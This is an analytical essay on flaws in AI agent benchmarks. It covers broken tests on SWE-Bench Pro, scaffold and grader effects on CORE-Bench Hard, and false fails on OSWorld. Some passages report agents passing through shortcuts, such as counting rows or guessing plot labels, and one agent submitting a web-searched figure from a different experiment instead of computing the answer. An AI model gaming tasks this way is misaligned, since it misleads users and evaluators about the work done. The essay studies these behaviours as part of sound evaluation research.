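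The remaining explanation is memorisation. Liu and colleagues tested for this by comparing older tasks with newer ones, since older fixes have had more time to spread online. They found no detectable link between the year of a fix and how often the ten best agents solved the task (the correlation was −0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero). This is weak evidence against memorisation, because even the newest fixes in SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, were public long before the companies trained these models.

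Memory and inference together probably explain most of the excess, but nobody has published the evidence needed to separate them. They may not be fully separable, since in django-14725 GPT-5.2 recalled a fact about Django and then inferred that the tests would check for it.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's note *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Like those in SWE-bench Verified, the tasks come from the history of real projects, but the fixes are longer and usually change several files.

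SWE-Bench Pro also seemed less contaminated. Its public tasks come from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. One argument for the benchmark is that these licences make AI companies less likely to train on the code deliberately. *AgentSeal*, an audit of whether the tasks and solutions can be found online, describes this argument and cautions that public availability doesn't prove that a model trained on them. When OpenAI tested whether models had memorised the tasks, it found fewer and milder cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

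The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The higher figure matches the score Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 in June, using its own scaffold. In the same post, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. The post appeared on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

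The audit began with an automated filter that read each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two separate ways.

In one review, several agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, independently investigated each task inside its codebase. They could run the tests, read other files and study how earlier attempts had failed. OpenAI gave them this access because nearby code and a project's conventions can often clarify a vague instruction. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark.

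In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They read the instructions, the tests and the original fix, and formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis. Disagreements went to further review. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types:

- Overly strict tests are what OpenAI had called narrow tests in February.
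- Underspecified prompts correspond to the earlier wide tests, and the label covers only requirements that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

This audit improves on the February one by using a filter to screen the whole public set. The February reviewers saw only tasks that a model had trouble solving, so they were unlikely to notice tests that were too easy to pass. But the engineers in the new audit still reviewed only flagged tasks, and they judged 249 of those 286 (87 percent) broken. As in February, they reviewed no ordinary tasks for comparison, so it is hard to tell how harsh they were or how many broken tasks the filter missed among the other 445.

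OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike the benchmark, since its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6 percent, more than 20 points behind Anthropic's best model. But it wasn't the only company to report problems. The Machine Herald (2026) reported in late May that Datacurve had found significant error rates in the benchmark's graders. Datacurve also had a commercial interest, because it was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE.

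### The implied ceiling of SWE-Bench Pro

Only part of the 34.1 percent lowers the ceiling. A low-coverage test makes a task easier to pass, so it can't hold a score down. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the engineers chose the low-coverage label most often. Subtracting those tasks leaves 24.7 percent with flaws that can reject correct work, so the implied ceiling is 75.3 percent.

Mythos 5 scored 80.3 percent, 5 points above the implied ceiling of 75.3 percent. Even if it passed every other task, it must have passed at least about a fifth (5.0 / 24.7) of the tasks that reject correct work, or roughly 36 of 180.

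The true share is probably higher, because no model is likely to pass every other task. With b = 0.247 and S = 0.803, the score equation gives these combinations:

| Pass rate on all other tasks (p) | Pass rate needed on tasks that reject correct work (q) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 95% | 35% |
| 90% | 51% |

The calculation depends on the engineers' labels. The engineers often gave a task more than one label, so a task they labelled mainly as low-coverage might also have an overly strict test. If so, more than 24.7 percent of the tasks reject correct work, and the ceiling is lower. If the engineers were too harsh, the ceiling is higher, but they would have to be wrong about at least 36 of the 180 tasks for it to reach the score. The calculation also counts every task with a misleading or incomplete prompt as one that rejects correct work, and it assumes that Anthropic used the same tasks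 and tests that OpenAI audited.

The agents' review leads to a similar result. It found low-coverage tests in 4.1 percent of the benchmark, which leaves 23.3 percent with the other flaws and implies a ceiling of 76.7 percent. Mythos 5 would then have passed at least 15 percent of the tasks with those other flaws.

A pass rate of 20 percent on tasks with unfair tests isn't remarkable, since the 30 older agents that Aggarwal and Hu studied passed 31 percent of the tasks the two researchers flagged on SWE-bench Verified. The score on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore much easier to explain than the one on SWE-bench Verified, where Mythos Preview passed at least 51 of 82 tasks, or 62 percent. Ordinary inference and some luck might explain the SWE-Bench Pro score, particularly since OpenAI writes that overly strict tests reject "many" correct solutions, not all.

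### What a pass on a broken task is evidence of

What a pass shows depends on the task's flaw. To pass an overly strict test, an agent usually has to solve the problem and also match a detail missing from the instructions. Passing is still evidence of programming ability, but it doesn't show that an agent that failed is less capable. To pass a test for extra features, an agent has to do more than the instructions required. A pass on a low-coverage test may mean only that the agent did part of the work. If the prompt contradicts the tests, the agent passes by doing something other than what the user requested, which would be a fault in ordinary use.

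A pass is stronger evidence of memory when the required detail is harder to guess. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model saw a task's solution in training, and that it passes 90 percent of the time if it did. If the test requires an unusual name that a model without this memory would find only 5 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability of memory from 30 to 89 percent:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.89

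If the test accepts one of two obvious options, the model would pass half the time without remembering the solution, and the same calculation gives 44 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a pass on a task like pylint-4551 is hard to interpret. The name `get_annotation` looks much less arbitrary to someone who has read the rest of the code than to someone who has read only the issue.

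Passes on broken tasks also affect comparisons between models. Mythos Preview passed about 65 more tasks on SWE-bench Verified than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had passed 31 of the tasks that OpenAI's engineers judged broken, it would have failed 45 of the sound ones. Mythos Preview could then have gained at most 45 passes on sound tasks, so at least 20 of its additional passes would have come from broken ones.

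## CORE-Bench Hard: a stall caused by the scaffold and the grader

OpenAI's audits of the two SWE-bench benchmarks looked for broken tasks and didn't test whether the scaffold was lowering the agents' scores. On CORE-Bench Hard, the scaffold mattered more than the broken tasks. The benchmark has 45 tasks, each of which requires an agent to reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. In late November 2025, the best score with the standard scaffold was 51 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, had scored 42 percent, but by December 3 its score had risen to 95 percent.

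### How the benchmark works

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code that others can run. Half of the papers are for developing agents and the other half are for testing them. In the Hard version, the agent gets only the code, the data and a file of instructions. It has to install the right software libraries, work out which command to run, and find the answers in the output, such as the accuracy of a neural network after ten rounds of training. The agent passes a task only if it answers every question in it correctly.

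Installing old research software is often the hardest part, because libraries change and stop working together. In 2024 the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, passed 21 percent of the tasks. Agents often spent their whole budget repeatedly trying to install the same library. Raising the budget from $4 to $10 per task increased the score on the development tasks only from 26 to 31 percent.

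The best agent ran in CORE-Agent, a scaffold that Siegel and colleagues adapted from a general-purpose one. They read the logs of failed runs and added hints, such as telling the agent to install everything the code needs before running it. Without these changes, GPT-4o passed only 7 percent of the tasks.

CORE-Agent later became the standard scaffold for this benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), where a team based at Princeton University compares models under the same conditions. It seemed a good choice, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that it beat a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons. Opus 4.5 also scored higher with CORE-Agent (42 percent) than with the general-purpose scaffold (33 percent), according to HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

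So the scores looked like a fair measure of the models, and they had stopped rising. Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, had scored 51 percent, and two newer Claude models had scored lower.

### Changing the scaffold

The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming, and it scored 78 percent. HAL's Sayash Kapoor announced the result in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, after the team had spent three days checking it. Carlini also ran three older Claude models. Converted from percentages to numbers of tasks, the scores on HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard are:

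| Model | Released | Tasks passed in CORE-Agent | Tasks passed in Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15 of 45 | 21 of 45 | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 23 of 45 | 19 of 45 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 20 of 45 | 28 of 45 | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 19 of 45 | 35 of 45 | +16 |

With CORE-Agent, the scores peak in August and then fall, but with Claude Code, the two newest models score well above the older ones. Both columns cover the same models and tasks, so the stall came from pairing these models with CORE-Agent.

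Opus 4.1 is the only one of the four that did better in the old scaffold. But nearly all the scores on the leaderboard come from single runs, and chance could easily produce a difference of four tasks out of 45. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet agent scored 73 percent on 15 customer-service tasks and 87 percent when the researchers repeated the run with identical settings. Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is too large to explain by chance. So there is good evidence that the scaffold affected the models differently, but only weak evidence that Opus 4.1 works better in CORE-Agent.

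The scaffold also affects scores on other benchmarks. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, ran four models in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and neither scaffold was consistently better.

Switching scaffolds doesn't usually change the whole ranking of models on CORE-Bench Hard. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how well different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of HAL's nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard had the highest agreement, at 0.85, and a web-browsing benchmark had the lowest, at 0.15. But models on CORE-Bench Hard score anywhere from 4 to 78 percent, and with a spread that wide, two scaffolds can agree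 on which models are weak and still disagree about which is best. Disagreement about the best models matters most when judging a stall, because a stall is a claim about the top few.

### Correcting the grader

Carlini also noticed that the grader had rejected some correct answers. The HAL team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, marked eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth from the benchmark. This raised the score from 78 to 95.5 percent, or 42 of 44 tasks. The two remaining failures were real, because the agent could not resolve conflicts between software packages or identify the relevant results.

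The published counts are off by one, because 35 passes plus 8 make 43, not 42. The removed task may have been among the original 35 passes, or one of the eight regraded tasks may already have counted as a pass. Either way, Opus 4.5 had passed 34 of the 36 sound tasks and one of the nine broken ones.

Nine of the 45 tasks were broken, which implied a maximum score of 80 percent. Opus 4.5 scored 78 percent in Claude Code, one task short of that maximum, so scores would soon have stalled again without the regrading. Broken tasks can't explain the earlier stall at 51 percent, which was 29 points below the maximum.

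The most technical of the grading faults came from an attempt to be fair. Some research code gives slightly different results each time, so Siegel and colleagues ran every paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the 95 percent prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 95 percent of the time. For three runs, the interval is:

mean ± 4.30 · s · √(1 + 1/3)

Here s is the standard deviation of the three results. If they are 0.909, 0.912 and 0.915, then s is 0.003 and the grader accepts anything from 0.897 to 0.927. But if the code gives the same result every time, s is zero and the grader accepts only that number, so an agent fails if its computer produces a different twelfth decimal. s was zero for most questions, since only 17 of the benchmark's 181 had answers that varied between runs.

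Other questions were ambiguous. One asked for an accuracy figure that appeared unrounded in a text file and rounded in a chart. The answer key had the rounded figure, so an agent that read the text file failed despite giving the more precise value. The removed task was impossible because its code had to download a dataset from a dead link.

The new scaffold seems to account for about 36 points of the rise from 42 to 95.5 percent, and the grading for about 18. This split is imprecise because the leaderboard gives a manually corrected score only for the Claude Code run. Some of Opus 4.5's 26 failures in CORE-Agent were probably grading errors too.

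### Why strong agents reveal grading faults

The 2024 agents failed most tasks through their own errors, so the grader's strictness rarely mattered. Suppose an agent does correct work on 20 percent of the 45 tasks, and at the same rate on the eight that the HAL team later regraded. The agent would fail 36 tasks through its own errors and one or two more through false fails, where the grader rejects correct work. Fewer than one in 20 of its failures would be false fails. By contrast, when Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code, seven or eight of its ten failures were false fails.

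Strong agents also solve tasks in ways the designers didn't plan for. Kapoor writes that Opus 4.5 often used a slightly different but correct technique, which the grader marked as wrong. When several strong agents fail the same task without any visible mistake, the task itself may be at fault. For example, one question asked which line in a plot was highest at a certain point. The designers had run the code three times and got the same answer each time, but several agents failed the task even though they seemed to have done everything right. The team ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied.

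The dead link is different, because links break over time regardless of how good the agents are. But an agent from 2024 that couldn't install the software would never have reached the download, so nobody would have noticed the broken link.

A search of agent logs can miss grading errors if it doesn't look for them. Two months before the correction, Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the logs of CORE-Bench and two other benchmarks. In roughly 40 percent of failed tasks, the agent hit at least one obstacle, such as a missing file or a crashing browser. They also looked for broken instructions, failed tool calls and shortcuts, among other things, but none of their six categories covered correct answers that the grader had rejected.

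### The audit of June 2026

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues later published a larger audit, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They again used language models to read the logs and checked the flagged tasks by hand. This time they asked whether answers marked wrong were correct, whether agents that passed had reproduced the paper, and whether the answer was already in a file.

They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. Seven had grading errors, four were unsolvable, three had faulty or unclear questions, and one had a wrong answer in the key. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts. In one, the agent could count rows in a data file instead of running the analysis. In another, it could guess the label of a blue line because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so 31 of the 45 had at least one.

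Most of the errors lower a score, but shortcuts inflate it. The December check covered only answers that the grader had failed, so it could raise Opus 4.5's score but could not remove passes that relied on shortcuts. The 95.5 percent is therefore probably somewhat too high as a measure of how often the agent reproduced a paper.

Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 to produce a corrected benchmark of 39 tasks, CORE-Bench v1.1. They also prepared 19 tasks mostly from other fields. The table gives some of their results, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. Codex CLI is the command-line version of Codex.

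| Scaffold and model | CORE-Bench v1.1 (39 tasks) | Other fields (19 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (91.0–100) | not run |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 97.4% (86.8–99.5) | 100% (83.2–100) |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex | 97.4% (86.8–99.5) | 89.5% (68.6–97.1) |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4, medium effort | 94.9% (83.1–98.6) | 89.5% (68.6–97.1) |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (79.7–97.3) | not run |
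| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (76.4–95.9) | not run |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5 | 84.6% (70.3–92.8) | 89.5% (68.6–97.1) |
| CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% (67.3–91.0) | not run |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4, medium effort | 51.3% (36.2–66.1) | not run |

GPT-5.4 is now the clearest case of a scaffold effect. At the same reasoning effort, and with the known grading faults fixed, it passed 20 tasks in CORE-Agent and 37 in Codex CLI. The 37 included all 20 that it had passed in CORE-Agent. If the difference were due to luck, it would probably have failed a few of those 20 in Codex CLI.

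For Opus 4.5, the gap between the scaffolds shrank from 16 tasks to 3. In CORE-Agent, the model passed 32 tasks of v1.1, at most 10 of which were new. It therefore passed at least 22 of the original tasks kept after the audit, although it had previously passed only 19 of all 45 original tasks. Better grading probably explains part of this improvement, which suggests that the December comparison overstated the effect of the scaffold. Changes to the setup or variation between runs may explain the rest.

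In December, Kapoor had suggested two explanations, that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code and that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but got in the way of stronger ones. The new scores for Opus 4.6 fit neither, because it passed every task in CORE-Agent and three fewer in Claude Code. GPT-5.4's would fit both. Whatever the cause, a scaffold that suits one strong model can halve another's score.

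Even updating the same scaffold can sharply lower an unchanged model's score. GPT-5.1 scored about 40 percent higher in one version of Codex CLI than in a later one, where it issued a third fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much text.

### The 56 remaining failures

Nadgir and colleagues also examined ten runs of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on v1.1, in which the agents failed 56 times in all. With the help of a language model, they sorted the failures by cause:

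| Cause | Failures | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated or reported the wrong quantity | 18 | CORE-Agent (14) |
| Ran out of time after repeated failed fixes | 14 | OpenCode (8) |
| Gave up without an answer | 7 | OpenCode (5) |
| Could not install the required software | 6 | OpenCode (6) |
| Fell back on reading a chart or searching the web | 5 | CORE-Agent (5) |
| Ran out of time while slow code was running | 3 | Claude Code (2) |
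| Rounding or precision | 2 | CORE-Agent (2) |
| Wrong answer format | 1 | Codex CLI (1) |

The causes differ sharply even between the two scaffolds in which all three models ran, CORE-Agent and the open-source OpenCode. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 percent in both, with seven failures in each, but it failed only one of the same tasks in both.

In one task, for example, the agent has to run a neural network and report how well it classifies the data. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. Instead of repairing them, GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 recreated the same broken links and passed. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 fixed a different bug and calculated the right answer, but reached the 45-minute limit before it could submit. So one of these two failures, out of 56 in total, came from a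 poor decision by GPT-5.4 and the other from the time limit.

Agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for agents that rewrote it from scratch. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, so it doesn't seem to arise because agents rewrite code on harder tasks. Agents repaired the code 82 percent of the time in Codex CLI but only 49 percent of the time in CORE-Agent. The scaffold therefore seems to affect scores partly by changing how often the model repairs code instead of rewriting it.

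None of the 56 failures marks a capability limit. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each passed every task in at least one scaffold, and Opus 4.6 passed them all in CORE-Agent. This doesn't mean that any one agent can reliably score 100 percent, because counting the best of several attempts also counts lucky passes, and a user doesn't know in advance which scaffold will work.

### Fresh tasks from other fields

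Even if regrading confirms that an agent's answers were right, the agent might do worse on papers that nobody had used to improve it. Developers who work with a benchmark for a year see which tasks fail and adjust the hints, time limits and tools accordingly, so a high score may reflect those adjustments.

The 19 tasks from other fields test this. Ten come from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Nadgir and colleagues ran twelve versions of the Codex CLI agent on both sets, varying the model and its settings. Across all twelve, the pass rate was 94 percent on the v1.1 tasks and 91 percent on the new ones. If the agents had depended on adjustments to the old tasks, the drop would probably have been much larger.

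However, all twelve agents ran in Codex CLI with OpenAI models. None used Claude Code or CORE-Agent, which was built around this benchmark, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.5's 95 percent would carry over to other fields. The new tasks also keep the old format, so an agent adapted to that format would still benefit.

The task selection may also have inflated the agents' scores. Nadgir and colleagues started the final runs with 24 tasks, studied the ones that agents failed, and removed five as flawed. Removing broken tasks is reasonable, but nobody checked the passed tasks as closely at that stage. In the worst case, where all five removed tasks were sound and every agent failed them, the combined pass rate would be about 72 percent.

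With 19 tasks, the scores are also too imprecise to rank the agents. Nadgir and colleagues report that the top five are statistically indistinguishable, but their test treats the 19 tasks as if there were only about four. By that test, an agent that passed 11 of the 19 would tie with one that passed them all. The confidence intervals are more informative, and even for the two agents with perfect scores, they extend down to 83 percent.

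A harder check is to use papers from outside CodeOcean, the benchmark's source. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) notes that CodeOcean projects are unusually easy to reproduce because their authors have already packaged them to run. Nadgir and colleagues also had five data scientists try to reproduce results from 20 other papers, sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and sometimes without AI. With the agent, 18 of 25 attempts matched the published result, compared with 15 of 25 without it. In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, it needed no human help after being started. The seven failures with the agent are hard to interpret, since nobody had confirmed that all of these papers could be reproduced.

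The same difficulty arises on a much larger scale in Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*. They used their workflow to try to reproduce 4,452 economics papers from the published code and data, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. These papers have no answer key, so each discrepancy could be an error in the paper or a mistake by the AI.

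## OSWorld: how much of the gap wrong grading explains

Wrong grading lowered agents' scores on OSWorld, but it probably explains no more than half of the points they were missing, and perhaps much less. While CORE-Bench's grader compares an agent's answers with a key, OSWorld's checks what the agent has changed on a computer, such as a setting or a slide, and often more than one result is acceptable. The best agent scored 90 percent a year after a commenter on the forum LessWrong predicted, in mid-2025, that grading faults might hold scores at around 70 percent.

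### How OSWorld works

*OSWorld* (2024) gives an agent an instruction and a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs Linux and ordinary programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. The agent sees screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard commands. When it finishes, a script checks whether the machine is in the right state, regardless of the steps the agent took.

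OSWorld has 369 tasks, but most evaluations leave out eight that need Google Drive. Most tasks take fewer than ten steps, according to a review by Epoch AI, and a person typically needs about two minutes for each. One task asks the agent to fill the background of an open image with green without changing the object in front of it. About 8 percent of the tasks are impossible by design, and the agent passes them by saying they can't be done. College students completed 72 percent of the original tasks.

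### Why the checks go wrong

About a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend, and the grading script looks for elements at exact positions in the code of a Tripadvisor page. If Tripadvisor rearranges the page, every agent fails. Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that changes like this had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, lowering the score of ByteDance's agent UI-TARS in that section by 28 points.

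Grading scripts also reject valid results that the designers hadn't thought of. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a post by the group that maintains the benchmark, describes a task to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent that selects both paragraphs at once also double-spaces the empty line between them, while one that formats them separately does not. Both results are valid, so the script has to accept both. Another task asked for a custom background in the code editor VS Code. The designers had marked it as impossible, but agents did it by installing an extension.

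Other instructions are unclear. One asks the agent to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the intended meaning was clear enough. Another asks for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th", but the script also requires pickup and return at noon, which isn't in the instruction. A few scripts are too lenient. When a user says a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little, the script accepts any smaller zoom level, even an unreadable 10 percent.

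### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

XLANG Lab released a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. About ten people had spent two months working through roughly 300 problems reported by AI companies and other users. They mostly rewrote the scripts rather than the tasks so that scores would stay comparable.

For website tasks, many scripts now check the address of the page the agent reached instead of the page's code. The team replaced some sites that block automated visitors and moved bookings to dates that were still available. It added alternative correct results to the answer keys and made the scripts accept small differences in colour, units and formatting. It also fixed start-up faults, such as a task that moved the cursor before the document had finished loading. XLANG Lab began running submitted agents itself on cloud machines because developers had been testing in different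 environments and sometimes on modified tasks.

Epoch AI reviewed a later version and still found serious errors in about 10 percent of the tasks. If all of those tasks rejected correct work, the maximum score would be about 90 percent. But some of the errors make a task easier, so the true maximum is probably higher.

### The prediction of a stall near 70 percent

The LessWrong commenter argued that OSWorld graded changing websites with fixed assumptions, so its scores might saturate around 70 percent and the problem would probably get worse. The comment seems to predate the July revision. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, gives these record scores since then:

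| Date | Record score | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 60.8% | CoACT-1 |
| October 2025 | 69.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5, best of ten attempts |
| December 2025 | 72.6% | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, best of ten attempts |
| February 2026 | 74.5% | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| April 2026 | 80.4% | Holo3 |
| May 2026 | 83.6% | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 |
| July 2026 | 90.2% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent |

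The prediction was wrong, although the commenter was right that website changes had broken tasks. It seemed right for a while, because the record rose by less than 5 points from October to February, and the first two scores near 70 percent came from systems that tried each task ten times and had an AI judge pick the best attempt. Then the record rose by almost 16 points in five months.

Website problems were too small to cause a stall at 70 percent. The 13 broken Chrome tasks made up only 3.5 percent of the benchmark, and XLANG Lab repaired many website tasks soon afterwards. Narrow answer keys probably explain more of the gap. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), the paper behind the Agent S3 entries, looked at 159 tasks on which some attempts had passed and others had failed. On 35 of them, the judge picked an attempt that the benchmark had graded as a failure. People who checked those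 attempts by hand agreed with the judge on 23, which is about 6 percent of the benchmark. They did not check tasks on which every attempt had failed, where a broken grader is most likely to go unnoticed. Still, 6 points is far less than the 30 that the prediction required.

Some of the later rise may come from repairs to the benchmark rather than better agents. After the July revision, XLANG Lab had changed a further 10 percent or so of the task instructions by the time the best score neared 70 percent. Even if agents had always failed those tasks before the changes and always passed them afterward, that would explain only about 10 of the 29 points gained since August 2025.

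Scores also depend on the scaffold. Anthropic first reported 79.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and later 85.4 percent with a revised scaffold, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent scores. The agent that scored 90.2 percent can also run code, which helps because scripts and terminal commands can replace much or all of the clicking in almost half of the tasks, according to Epoch AI. Among models without that option, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 86.0 percent. Agents with and without that option score well above 70 percent, although Dong, Zhan and Hu found that the top ten fall into only two statistically distinct groups.

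### The audit of failed runs

Dong and colleagues checked how often the scripts were wrong by reviewing 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failed. Of these, 57 came from the revised version of OSWorld and 93 from four benchmarks of web tasks. For the OSWorld sample, they took 20 failed runs from each of three agents, spread across the applications, and set aside one per agent to develop their categories.

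GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately read the reasoning, actions and screenshots of every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' verdicts or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. The audit relies on the models' verdicts alone for the remaining 46 runs.

| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Agent really failed | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
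|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The broken-task category covers runs that no agent could have passed. OSWorld has two such runs, and both seem to come from a single task, which asks for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery.

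The verdicts involve a lot of judgment. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, one human group judged that 20.2 percent of the recorded failures were graded wrongly, while the other put the share at 13.5 percent. GPT-5.5 also put it at 13.5 percent, and Claude at 7.7 percent. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10, so an audit based only on text logs could miss a large share of them.

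Dong and colleagues sampled only failed runs, so their audit gives no rate of false passes. The lenient zoom script shows that false passes can happen on OSWorld. Without knowing how common they are, nobody can say whether fully correct grading would raise or lower an agent's score.

### How many of the missing points grading explains

Dong, Zhan and Hu later wrote that about one in six failed OSWorld runs in the audit was a false fail. The audit's figure is 8 of 57, or 14.0 percent, which is closer to one in seven. Adding the two runs on the broken task gives 17.5 percent, so "one in six" better fits the share of all wrong verdicts. The difference hardly matters with such a small sample, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of false fails runs from about 7 to 25 percent.

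The best scores were a little above 80 percent when the audit came out in July 2026. At 80 percent, a fifth of the runs fail. If the audit's rate of 14.0 percent for false fails applies to those runs, correct grading would add 2.8 points, and about 17 points of failures would remain. At the top of the confidence interval, it would add only 5 points.

Those figures depend on the rate being the same for every agent, but it probably rises as agents improve, as on CORE-Bench. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) had people regrade two agents' runs on OSWorld-Verified. They don't report the pass rates from human grading directly, but one can calculate them from the accuracy figures for AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 55.9 percent of the tasks according to the scripts and about 66 percent according to people, so more than a fifth of its failed runs were really passes.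 Regrading raised the pass rate of a small version of UI-TARS from 22.4 percent to about 30, which is only about a tenth of its failed runs.

As a share of all tasks, though, the two corrections are similar, at about 10 and 8 points. If false fails still took 10 points from an agent scoring 80 percent, they would explain half of the gap. That is close to the most they could explain, because the agent that scored 90.2 percent failed fewer than 10 percent of the tasks for any reason. At a score of 80 percent, wrong grading therefore probably explained between 3 and 10 of the 20 missing points.

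### Failed runs and repeatedly failed tasks

The 14.0 percent can't be compared directly with SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's engineers judged 59.4 percent of audited coding tasks broken, so it doesn't show that OSWorld is graded far better. OpenAI audited tasks that one model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, whereas Dong and colleagues sampled individual failed runs. Repeated attempts filter out failures caused by bad luck, which leaves a higher share of broken tasks.

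Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 10 have graders that reject everything, and an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on each of the other 90. In a single run, it fails the 10 broken tasks and about 18 sound ones, so about 36 percent of its failures are on broken tasks. If it tries every task five times, it will almost never fail a sound task all five times (the expected number of such tasks is 90 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.03), so almost 100 percent of the tasks it fails every time are broken. The share of failures an audit attributes to broken tasks therefore depends on whether it examines all failures from one run or only the tasks the agent fails every time, even when the agent and benchmark are the same.

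The two audits also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers judged whether each task was flawed, while Dong and colleagues judged whether the agent had done the work in a particular run. The regrading of failed coding patches is a closer match to the OSWorld audit, and it suggested that strict tests caused 39 percent of one leading agent's failures. That agent scored about 79 percent, and the OSWorld figure might be higher too if all the sampled runs came from agents that strong.

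### What the other failures look like

Among the 122 real failures in the audit, the most common cause was the agent repeating an action without noticing that it had no effect (36 runs). One agent on WorkArena clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". In another 20 runs the agent kept replanning without finding a workable alternative, and in 18 it violated a requirement of the task. Only 9 failures began with a click in the wrong place or on the wrong control. These counts cover all five benchmarks, and the two AI reviewers agreed only moderately on the causes.

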